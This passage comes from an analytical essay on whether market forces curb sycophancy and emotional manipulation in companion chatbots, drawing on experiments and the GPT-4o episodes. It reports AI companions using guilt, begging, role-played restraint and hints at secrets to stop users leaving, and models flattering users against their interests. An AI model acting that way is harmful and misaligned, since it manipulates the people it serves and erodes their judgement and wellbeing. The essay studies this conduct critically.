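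Users like these need to be able to leave without feeling that they are abandoning someone, but they don't need everyone else to quit at the same time. Their problem is closer to an internality than to a collective trap, and a company could fix it on its own by changing how its companion behaves.

### Companies that fear a warmer rival

A company may decide not to fix such a problem if it expects the fix to drive users to a rival that hasn't made it. The companies are then in a collective trap, even if their users are not. In *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, Bernstein (2026) argues that no company offering AI companions can act safely alone, because its users would leave for more engaging competitors. Bernstein wants regulators to approve companions before they go on sale and to be able to recall unsafe ones, which would hold every company to the same minimum.

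The worked example shows why companies might accept such a rule. Suppose two companies each offer validation of 3.5 and split the customers evenly. If one drops to 2 at the same price, it loses its customers. If both drop to 2 and nobody gives up chatbots, they still split the customers evenly, so neither loses anything. Each would be willing to improve its product if it could be sure the other would too.

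In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) analyze when competition pushes companies to make their platforms more addictive. In their model, a person first decides which platforms to join and then divides her time among them. Platforms earn money from that time. A more addictive platform is less attractive to join but takes up more of her time once she has joined.

Competition has two opposite effects. It gives people alternatives, so a platform has to offer a better service to persuade them to join. But it also gives each platform a reason to take time from its rivals. Competition makes platforms less addictive when people have plenty of spare time. When they have none, a platform that becomes more addictive can gain time only by taking it from other platforms, and competition makes the service worse. If making a platform more addictive also costs money, all the platforms may earn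 more if they all become less addictive.

In Ichihashi and Kim's model, platforms have no reason to be addictive when they charge a price that doesn't depend on time spent. This supports the view that chatbots funded by advertising are a greater worry than those funded by subscriptions. But Ichihashi and Kim assume that people foresee how addictive a service will be before they join. If they can't, a subscription company may still gain from fostering dependence.

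If companies are competing to offer warmer chatbots, their models should be getting warmer over time. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. This is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that sycophancy was not rising, because a model can become friendlier without agreeing more often with what the user is inclined to do.

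The rise in warmth is consistent with Bernstein's argument but doesn't prove it. Developers may have made their models friendlier only because users liked them that way, without any company wanting to stop. Bernstein gives no example of a company that wanted to make its companion chatbot safer but held back because of a rival.

Competition to make chatbots warmer may have a natural limit, because people in Kirk and colleagues' experiment liked moderately warm versions best and disliked the warmest. But the moderately warm setting also produced the most attachment. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from neutral to that setting, so companies could still win users by making their chatbots warmer, and more of those users would become attached.

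### Harms too rare for customers to notice

The most severe harms raise a different problem because most users never experience them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated what share of its users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted those percentages into numbers of people, assuming about 800 million weekly users.

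| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so the total lies between 1.2 million and just under 3 million. With a billion weekly users, the same percentages would come to 700,000, 1.5 million and 1.5 million people.

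These figures count people who show signs of trouble, not people whom ChatGPT has harmed. Many would have been psychotic or suicidal anyway, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. The estimates are also uncertain. OpenAI points out that a detector for something so rare will flag some people by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000, mistakes alone would produce a figure of 0.05%, most of the 0.07% reported for psychosis and mania. The detector could also miss people who hide their distress. Even so, the figures give a rough idea of how many vulnerable people ChatGPT reaches each week.

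Tail harms can be very costly without showing up in sales. Suppose that a chatbot causes one severe harm a year for every 100,000 users, and that each harm is valued at $10 million. The cost is then:

$10 million ÷ 100,000 = $100 per user per year

That is slightly more than the $96 a year that ChatGPT's $8-a-month plan costs. If customers had to pay for the harm as well as the service, the price would more than double. Yet each year, 99,999 of the 100,000 users have no bad experience to complain about. Someone who knows 50 other users has about a one in 2,000 chance of knowing someone who is harmed that year.

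Now suppose that a safeguard costs $20 per user per year and would prevent half of these harms. It would prevent $50 of harm per user, so it is worth having. But if the company raises its price to pay for the safeguard, nearly all of its customers will notice only that they are paying $20 more, and a rival without the safeguard can undercut the company.

Better information would have a limited effect because the risk is not spread evenly. Suppose that all of the harm falls on the most vulnerable 1% of users, and each of them faces a one in 1,000 chance of harm every year, equivalent to a cost of $10,000 a year. Everyone else faces no risk and has no selfish reason to leave, however well informed they are. The vulnerable users do have a reason to leave, but some of them are in the middle of a delusion or a suicidal crisis and may be the least able to judge the danger.

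Some safeguards cost little and barely affect ordinary users. OpenAI tested safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. This suggests that a company can add such a safeguard without driving customers away, but also that the safeguard won't attract any, so the company needs some other reason to pay for it.

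Publicity may give companies a reason to prevent rare harms. A single death can make news worldwide, and people often worry more about a vivid, rare danger than its likelihood warrants. Customers might therefore punish a company even though the harm is unlikely to affect them. But news coverage is a crude guide to safety. It depends on which families speak publicly and how striking their stories are, and customers learn little from it about whether another company's chatbot is safer.

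A stronger objection is that the benefits of chatbots may also be rare and large. In the survey by Maples and colleagues, 3% of student Replika users said that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. At that rate, 3,000 of every 100,000 users would say the same. If Replika had saved the life of just one of them, that would offset the one severe harm in the example. The survey can't show that it did, but a fair count would have to include the deaths that chatbots prevent.

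This objection works better against banning chatbots than against making them safer. A chatbot that prevents one death for each one it causes has no net effect on deaths, but a version that keeps the benefit and prevents the harm would still be worth $100 more per user each year. Customers are unlikely to demand that version. Lawsuits could give a company a reason to build it, but only if the company can pay the damages. At the hypothetical $100 per user, a company with 12 million users, as many as Character.AI has, would owe $1.2 billion a year. Character.AI's revenue is about $64 million a year at its August 2026 rate.

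## Experiments on whether users prefer and return to flattering chatbots

Customers can push companies to make chatbots less sycophantic only if they dislike sycophancy or notice what it does to them. Researchers have tested this in several ways, and the results depend on what they ask people and when.

A *stated preference* is what people say they want from chatbots in general. An *immediate rating* is their opinion of a conversation they have just had. *Return visits* show whether they come back, and *later regret* is how they judge the conversation after living with its consequences. A company sees return visits for every user, and ratings from the users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It learns about stated preferences only if it runs a survey, and it rarely hears about regret because users don't usually report back when a conversation has led to harm in their lives.

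Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Users' immediate ratings favour honesty less than these stated preferences do.

### Flattery compared with disapproval

Besides the experiment in which 800 people discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot, Cheng and colleagues ran two in which people imagined a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. Each person read one reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic replies in all three experiments, on seven-point scales.

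| Effect of sycophantic replies | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Real quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People were keener to return to the flattering chatbot, which also made them less willing to put things right with the other person in their dispute. This reluctance also appeared in the letters they wrote to that person. After a critical reply from the chatbot, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

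Many participants did not recognise the flattery and often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that people in political conversations also saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, but saw disagreeable ones as highly biased.

But the less popular chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiments openly disapproved of what the user had done. The researchers did not include a neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show that people would rather be told they were right than wrong, which is not very surprising. A company could instead offer a chatbot that sympathises and then asks how the other person felt. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. They may be right, but the experiments did not test whether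 users would reject a tactful alternative, and they measured only whether people said they would return.

### Flattery compared with an ordinary chatbot

Naveed and Fain tested something closer to the choice a company faces. They set up four versions of the same OpenAI model. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. Two others were told to flatter the user, one mildly and one strongly, and the fourth had no special instructions. They then asked 200 Americans to use one of the four versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard.

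The ordinary version was already quite sycophantic. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Afterwards, 82% of the objective version's answers were correct, compared with 60% for the ordinary version, 45% for the mildly flattering version and 9% for the strongly flattering one.

People nevertheless liked the objective version least. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.78 points lower than the ordinary version for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. But they did not rate either flattering version significantly higher than the ordinary one.

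This matches the slight dislike of extra flattery that Conlon and Schwardmann found. They had a better measure of whether people would return, because they asked participants to choose the same chatbot or a different one for a later task and gave some of them their choice. Making the chatbot more sycophantic lowered the share who kept it by 1.5 percentage points, while replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised it by 5.6 points. In this setting, a company would have gained more customers by improving its model than by adjusting the flattery.

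Both studies are consistent with the idea that chatbots already flatter about as much as users like. If so, customers are unlikely to correct the present level of sycophancy.

Two details of the study give reason to be less pessimistic. Naveed and Fain changed the chatbot's tone along with its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. If so, a company could keep the accuracy and change the tone. People also exchanged about as many messages with the objective version as with the ordinary one (3.6 and 3.4 per discussion), so a company that tracked only conversation length would have seen no reason to bring the flattery back. But with about 50 people per version and at most seven exchanges per topic, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

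When another 198 people used the four versions for feedback on two emails, the amount of flattery made no detectable difference to the quality of the final emails. For this kind of task, users had little reason to seek out or avoid a more honest chatbot.

### Letting people choose

If people differ in what they want, a company could offer several chatbot styles. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested which style people would choose. They had 500 Americans briefly discuss a personal problem with each of three unlabelled chatbots: one affirmed the user, one stayed impartial and one challenged the user's views. Participants then chose the one they most wanted to continue talking to.

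Of the participants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say its advice was the most objective.

The other 45% chose one of the less flattering chatbots, so there is demand for them. A company could offer all three without losing customers. But this would help only people who already wanted less flattery, and those who most need their account of a quarrel questioned may be the least likely to choose a chatbot that does so. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough. Each conversation lasted only three exchanges, however, and some people might have changed their minds after acting on the advice.

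### Emotional pressure when a user says goodbye

Companion chatbots can also retain users more directly. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users try to leave. Many say goodbye, as they would to a person. A farewell appeared in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

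The researchers had a language model play the user in six companion apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two researchers independently judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

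The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to consider more than profit. Its result shows that a companion app can politely let people leave. The audit doesn't show that the other companies planned these replies. On some apps, the researchers talked to popular fictional characters, and a possessive character may beg the user to stay because somebody wrote it that way.

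To test whether these replies keep people chatting, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer. The most effective one hinted that the companion had one more thing to say. People who received it stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages, compared with 16 seconds and 0.23 messages after an ordinary farewell. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, this tactic worked equally well after 5 or 15 minutes of conversation, so it doesn't require a long relationship.

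The hint kept people in the conversation by making them curious. The other tactics made some people angry enough to reply, though anger led to more messages, not longer stays. Enjoyment did not explain either effect. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In 75% of these, the user repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% of the users replied politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings. A company measuring usage would count all of this as extra engagement.

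### What the pressure costs the company

De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether this harmful tactic, which so far looks profitable, would drive customers away, and some of their results are good evidence for the market view. They showed 1,137 people a short exchange from a fictional companion app and asked how they would react, on scales from 0 to 100. The table shows these reactions alongside how long people in the earlier experiment stayed.

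| Reply to a goodbye | Time stayed | Would stop using the app | Would criticise it to others | Company is liable | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 46 | 35 | 58 | 17 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 | 36 | 64 | 17 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 43 seconds | 48 | 39 | 66 | 16 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 60 | 52 | 61 | 20 |
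| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 70 | 62 | 76 | 31 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in role play) | 63 seconds | 74 | 67 | 76 | 37 |

Of the cruder tactics, begging raised people's intention to stop using the app by 24 points, and arm-grabbing raised it by 28. Both also made people much more willing to warn others and more inclined to think the company should answer in court for its behaviour. A company that gained half a minute per conversation this way would be worse off if it also lost a large share of its customers.

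Some of this backlash also happened outside the experiment, unprompted. After one participant posted a screenshot of the companion's farewell on Reddit, others called their own companions "clingy", "whiny" and "possessive". A second post received 71 upvotes. Klein and Leffler's theory depends on customers talking to one another, and here they did so within days of a single 15-minute chat.

The penalties may be larger than those in the table, because the neutral reply in this last experiment was curt ("Okay. That's all for now") and a warmer one might have made fewer people want to leave.

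But the hint did not significantly worsen any of the four measures, although it kept people longest. Complaining that the user was leaving early raised only the liability rating. A company that tracked both usage and cancellations would have good reason to replace its chatbot's begging with hints at secrets, so pressure from customers would remove the tactics they found offensive but leave the most effective one in place.

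Even the crude tactics may not lose customers in practice. In the audit, begging accounted for 21% of the manipulative replies and physical restraint for 13%. If these replies drove users away as fast as the survey suggests, the companies should have wanted to remove them, though perhaps they had not noticed. People who read one line from a fictional app may also overestimate how quickly they would give up a companion they had talked to for months. The questions about liability are weaker evidence still, since they measure what the public thinks and not what a judge would decide.

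### What happens over several weeks

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. If people tire of flattery, or its harms become obvious to them, longer studies should show them turning against it.

Kirk and colleagues studied warmth, which overlaps with flattery but isn't the same thing. Their warm chatbots lost most of their early lead over the cold ones, partly because people tired of them and partly because people came to like the cold ones more. People never found the warm versions more helpful. A company that picks its model from first-day ratings will therefore overestimate how much people will value warmth later. Testing for a month would correct this error, but it wouldn't show that users' growing attachment is a problem, because attached users come back.

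The appeal of a chatbot that agrees with its users may last for weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, many involving something unwise, such as neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic version felt more understood from the start, and this feeling grew. They also consistently rated their conversations more helpful than the other two chatbot groups rated theirs.

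They became nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people with the neutral chatbot. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 points compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute much of this dissatisfaction to participants comparing how well the chatbot and real people seemed to understand them. If they are right, users will probably blame their friends rather than the chatbot, and the company will see only that users keep returning.

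The differences are small, and Ibrahim and colleagues treated social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They used a second model to strip validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies, which made it less affirming than an ordinary product. Participants did not drop out of the challenging version at a significantly higher rate, but this is weak evidence of how real customers would behave, because the researchers paid participants to finish.

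Using a chatbot for support may itself make people more likely to do so again. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice straight after the conversation, so the preference may not have lasted. Still, the result suggests that people can return to a chatbot because they have used it before, as well as because it helped them.

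### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

The OpenAI and MIT study that linked heavier use to loneliness tested chatbot formats and topics, and did not vary sycophancy. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

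Users of the engaging voice spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 4.4 minutes for text users. But for a given amount of use, the voice users were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than text users. The difference in dependence was 0.11 points on a five-point scale. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but slightly less dependent.

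This counts against the idea that anything that makes a chatbot more engaging makes it more harmful. But the comparison adjusts for time spent, and the engaging voice increased that time. If heavy use is harmful, which the trial can't establish, the adjustment could hide some of the voice's harm.

Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues note. The trial therefore can't show customers whether to use ChatGPT at all, or show OpenAI how much dependence its product causes.

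### Telling people about the flattery

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels could help users who don't notice sycophancy. Each of the 2,610 participants talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. One group saw no label, and the other three each saw a different banner throughout the conversation. The first said only that the chatbot was an AI. The second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong. The third also warned that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

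The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels made people trust the chatbot a little less and see it as less objective. They also made people less likely to say they would use it again, by 0.15 standard deviations for the second label and 0.11 for the third. These effects are small, but they are the kind a market needs to discourage flattery, because a flattering chatbot would lose some repeat business.

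Users who had just seen a warning label were about as sure that they were in the right as those who hadn't, and no more willing to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, because the data are compatible with the stronger labels reducing people's certainty by up to 0.2 standard deviations, more than the 0.15 that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

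People may learn more from experience with chatbots than from a banner. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants who used AI at least weekly were better than others at taking advice without being pushed further towards what they already wanted to do. This is only a correlation, and people who handle advice well may also use AI more. But if it reflects learning, the problem should shrink as users become more familiar with chatbots, at least for practical decisions.

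Which replies people prefer can also depend on what they are asked to consider. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots for subjective personal questions, compared a model's original replies with those of a retrained version. People preferred the original replies when asked only for their immediate preference. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained model's replies more often, though not by a clear majority.

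A company could ask its own users that second question at little cost. It could also ask them months later whether they were glad they had taken the chatbot's advice, which would measure regret more directly. The longest of these experiments lasted about a month, which is too short to show how most people would answer.

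## How users and companies responded when chatbot warmth changed

OpenAI abruptly changed ChatGPT's manner three times between April 2025 and February 2026, and each time users protested in public. All three changes involved GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. Unlike experiments, these episodes show how a company responds when customers object.

Unhappy customers can leave or complain, responses the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit" and "voice". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) uses this distinction to discuss the protests over GPT-4o. Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation depends on exit, because it relies on lost sales to punish the company. In the GPT-4o case, there is plenty of evidence that users complained but very little that they left.

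### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. Users on X and Reddit soon complained that it flattered them absurdly, and some began baiting it. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the update.

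OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, about three days after the full release. It was reacting to complaints and its own early usage data. It can't have been reacting to many lost renewals, because only about a tenth of monthly subscriptions come up for renewal in three days. The fault was also unusually easy to notice, since a single screenshot could show it.

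A week after the release, OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the measures OpenAI uses to score replies during training. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main measure that had kept sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

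OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The automated tests looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later described the release as "the wrong call".

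Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a fuller account of this decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. For this *New York Times* article, they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI put test users' approval ahead of expert testers' doubts | OpenAI, in its own post |
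| OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023, which was controversial internally | Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT, in an interview |
| Test users were more likely to come back daily to the April version | Four employees |
| The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up an internal channel to discuss the version's sycophancy | Three employees |

The first claim, which OpenAI confirms, matters most. Experiments have found that people often rate flattering replies highly, and in this case a company released a sycophantic model because its test users liked it. The employees say the update also did better on return visits. This fits OpenAI's general description of its A/B tests, which it says measure "usage patterns" among other things. But none of this shows that anyone at OpenAI wanted a sycophantic model, and the company behaved more like the party host in Kleinberg and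 colleagues' example, who refills the bowl because the guest keeps eating.

The people who complained may not have been typical users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call them OpenAI's "most vocal users", and the average user may have still liked the update. If so, publicity led OpenAI to correct a fault that would have looked like an improvement if judged by usage figures alone.

### What the rollback left in place

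The version OpenAI restored was from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering, and the March update was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept this version because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones. It remained the default for more than three months.

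In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, confirmed that these emails put the behaviour "on our radar". But the senders were delighted with ChatGPT, so they had no reason to ask OpenAI to change it. When other users complained in April that the flattery was ridiculous, OpenAI rolled back the update within days.

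After a study by OpenAI and MIT linked heavy use to worse outcomes, OpenAI's safety researchers also proposed encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues thought the study too small and poorly designed, and the idea stalled for months. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, published in August, notes that OpenAI had added a warning about overuse in the preceding week.

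After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release. It also said it would treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. These changes are a more useful correction than the rollback because they could catch the next sycophantic model before it reaches the public.

### The return of GPT-4o in August 2025

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusions more. The company presented users' lower emotional reliance as an improvement. Willison noted at the time that OpenAI gave ordinary users no transition period.

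Altman and colleagues took questions on Reddit the next day. The loss of GPT-4o was the most common complaint, according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*, and one user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". During the session, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for people on the $20-a-month Plus plan. By 12 August it was available to all paying users, and VentureBeat reported that he pledged to give "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

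On 15 August, OpenAI also announced that it was making GPT-5 itself "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question". BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had begun adding sycophancy tests to its release process only a few months earlier.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts on X from 6 to 14 August that used the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some posts did both, and many did neither. Lai also found that protesters resented losing their choice of model and often called it a violation of their rights.

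These posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show what most users wanted. *The GPT-4o Shock*, a 2025 study of Japanese and English reactions, records a similar mixture. It quotes one person who had cried all morning over a lost friend and another who thought GPT-5 reasoned poorly. OpenAI could have satisfied the second person by improving GPT-5, but the first wanted the old model back.

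These protests are also hard to treat as ordinary customer feedback. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, so the people most affected by a harmful attachment may campaign hardest to keep the product that caused it. But an attached user can also be right that a product helps him. One campaigner, Brandon Estrella, says that GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents.

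### A compromise in the autumn

In September, OpenAI began sending some sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. Turley confirmed this publicly on 27 September. The change let the company keep the warm model for subscribers while using a more cautious one where GPT-4o might do the most damage. Many campaigners objected to this too. Wu classed about 8% of intelligible #keep4o posts as mainly about this switching and other changes to how the model behaved.

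By October, OpenAI was worried about competition. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley had declared a "Code Orange" and written that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI could meet that target with many short visits, so it doesn't contradict the company's pledge not to optimise for time spent, but dependent users would count towards it as much as satisfied ones.

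In the same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Customers could now choose a personality like "friendly" or "quirky", and OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. Altman also promised to keep GPT-4o available to paying adults, at least for now, while acknowledging that the model was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want".

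### The retirement of GPT-4o in 2026

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Campaigners thought 15 days fell well short of "plenty of notice". In its press release, the #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". More than 21,000 people signed a petition, according to Small (2026), and activity under the hashtag peaked. This time OpenAI did not give in, although business and education customers kept GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April.

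OpenAI said it made the decision because newer models now had the personality improvements and warmth settings that users had asked for, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. According to a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima, people briefed on the decision said that officials had also found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move users to safer models. OpenAI's announcement did not mention this. By then, a judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users. The plaintiffs' lawyers say the suits forced the change, though they have an obvious interest in claiming credit.

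The 0.1% figure understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could use it. Only subscribers had access, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Many more might have used GPT-4o if it had still been the default.

Even so, OpenAI had little revenue to lose. Fortune (2026) put the number of daily GPT-4o users at about 100,000, while the *Journal* said it could be hundreds of thousands. At $20 a month, 100,000 subscribers bring in $24 million a year, and 500,000 bring in $120 million. Some of them would have stayed without GPT-4o, and OpenAI could afford to lose the rest, especially if keeping the model meant more lawsuits.

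The campaigners failed to save GPT-4o, but OpenAI said that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which were warmer and let users adjust that warmth. Wu analyzed 61,846 posts. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% argued that nothing else was an adequate substitute. A warmth setting may satisfy people who missed GPT-4o's style, but it can't restore a relationship with that particular model.

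### Replika's earlier reversal

Replika had already faced a similar protest. In February 2023 it removed erotic role-play, which many users considered part of a romantic relationship with their companion. A case study cited by Lai found that users experienced the change as their companion's death and felt betrayed by the company. In late March, Replika let users return to the earlier version, but only if they had joined before February.

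Replika and OpenAI both moved towards safety, and when attached users protested, each gave in to only some of them. Replika gave the older version back to existing users, while OpenAI gave it back to subscribers, whose departure would cost it the most. Replika's approach is safer in one respect, because new users can't become attached to the older version. OpenAI's approach let anyone with $20 a month choose the riskier model. Character.AI's users have also complained about restrictions.

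OpenAI had seen this kind of attachment as early as 2020, when Replika ran on its technology. After Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users had been foreseen.

### Whether pressure favours warmth

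These cases suggest that public pressure leads companies to remove flattery that people laugh at but keep the milder kind that people like. Embarrassment led OpenAI to withdraw blatant flattery within days, but protests by attached users led it to restore a warm and still sycophantic model even faster.

A simpler explanation, that users dislike sudden change, accounts for part of what happened. In both April and August, users wanted the previous version back, and OpenAI gave it to them. Many people in August also complained about the lack of warning or choice. But a dislike of sudden change doesn't explain why OpenAI went on to make GPT-5 itself warmer, or why it kept adding warmth settings to later models.

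The retirement of GPT-4o shows that companies don't always give in to users who are attached to a model. OpenAI held firm once few people used GPT-4o, a warmer replacement was available and lawsuits had made keeping it riskier. Demand for warmth also doesn't have to make chatbots more dangerous. If later models are warmer but less sycophantic and better at handling a crisis, companies have found a way to meet that demand safely. Sycophancy that persists wherever it is too subtle to mock would support the more pessimistic view.

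### Whether users left

The available usage figures don't show clearly how many people left ChatGPT because of a safety scandal. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users in April 2025. Windows Report's *OpenAI to Bring Back GPT-4o After GPT-5 Backlash* reported more than 700 million users in August, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported 800 million weekly users in November. Over the same months, newspapers reported cases of delusion, and Adam Raine's parents sued over his death.

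The scandals didn't stop ChatGPT from growing, but they may have slowed it. A net gain of 300 million users could mean that 310 million people joined and 10 million left, or 400 million joined and 100 million left. The totals also don't show why people left. Some may have moved to a better or cheaper rival.

There is some evidence that customers cancelled when OpenAI made its chatbot less warm. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) linked the August reversal to cancellations, and TechRadar reported more talk of cancelling in January 2026. But talk of cancelling is a poor measure of how many people cancelled. Only 2.3% of the intelligible posts in Wu's study were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o, which suggests that the campaigners were more interested in persuading OpenAI than in leaving, though people who had already left may have stopped posting.

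Daily estimates of app sales might show a fall in ChatGPT's revenue after OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025. Wu cites an estimate by the analytics company Appfigures that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose by 22% on the day OpenAI announced the model in May 2024. However, app sales don't include people who subscribe through the website, and a cancelled subscription usually runs until the end of the month.

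OpenAI could do better by using its own records to compare cancellations among subscribers who had used GPT-4o heavily with cancellations among those who had rarely used it. The difference would give a reasonable estimate of what removing the model cost. The cost of a safety scandal is harder to measure because both groups hear the news.

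## Private lawsuits and what they can deter

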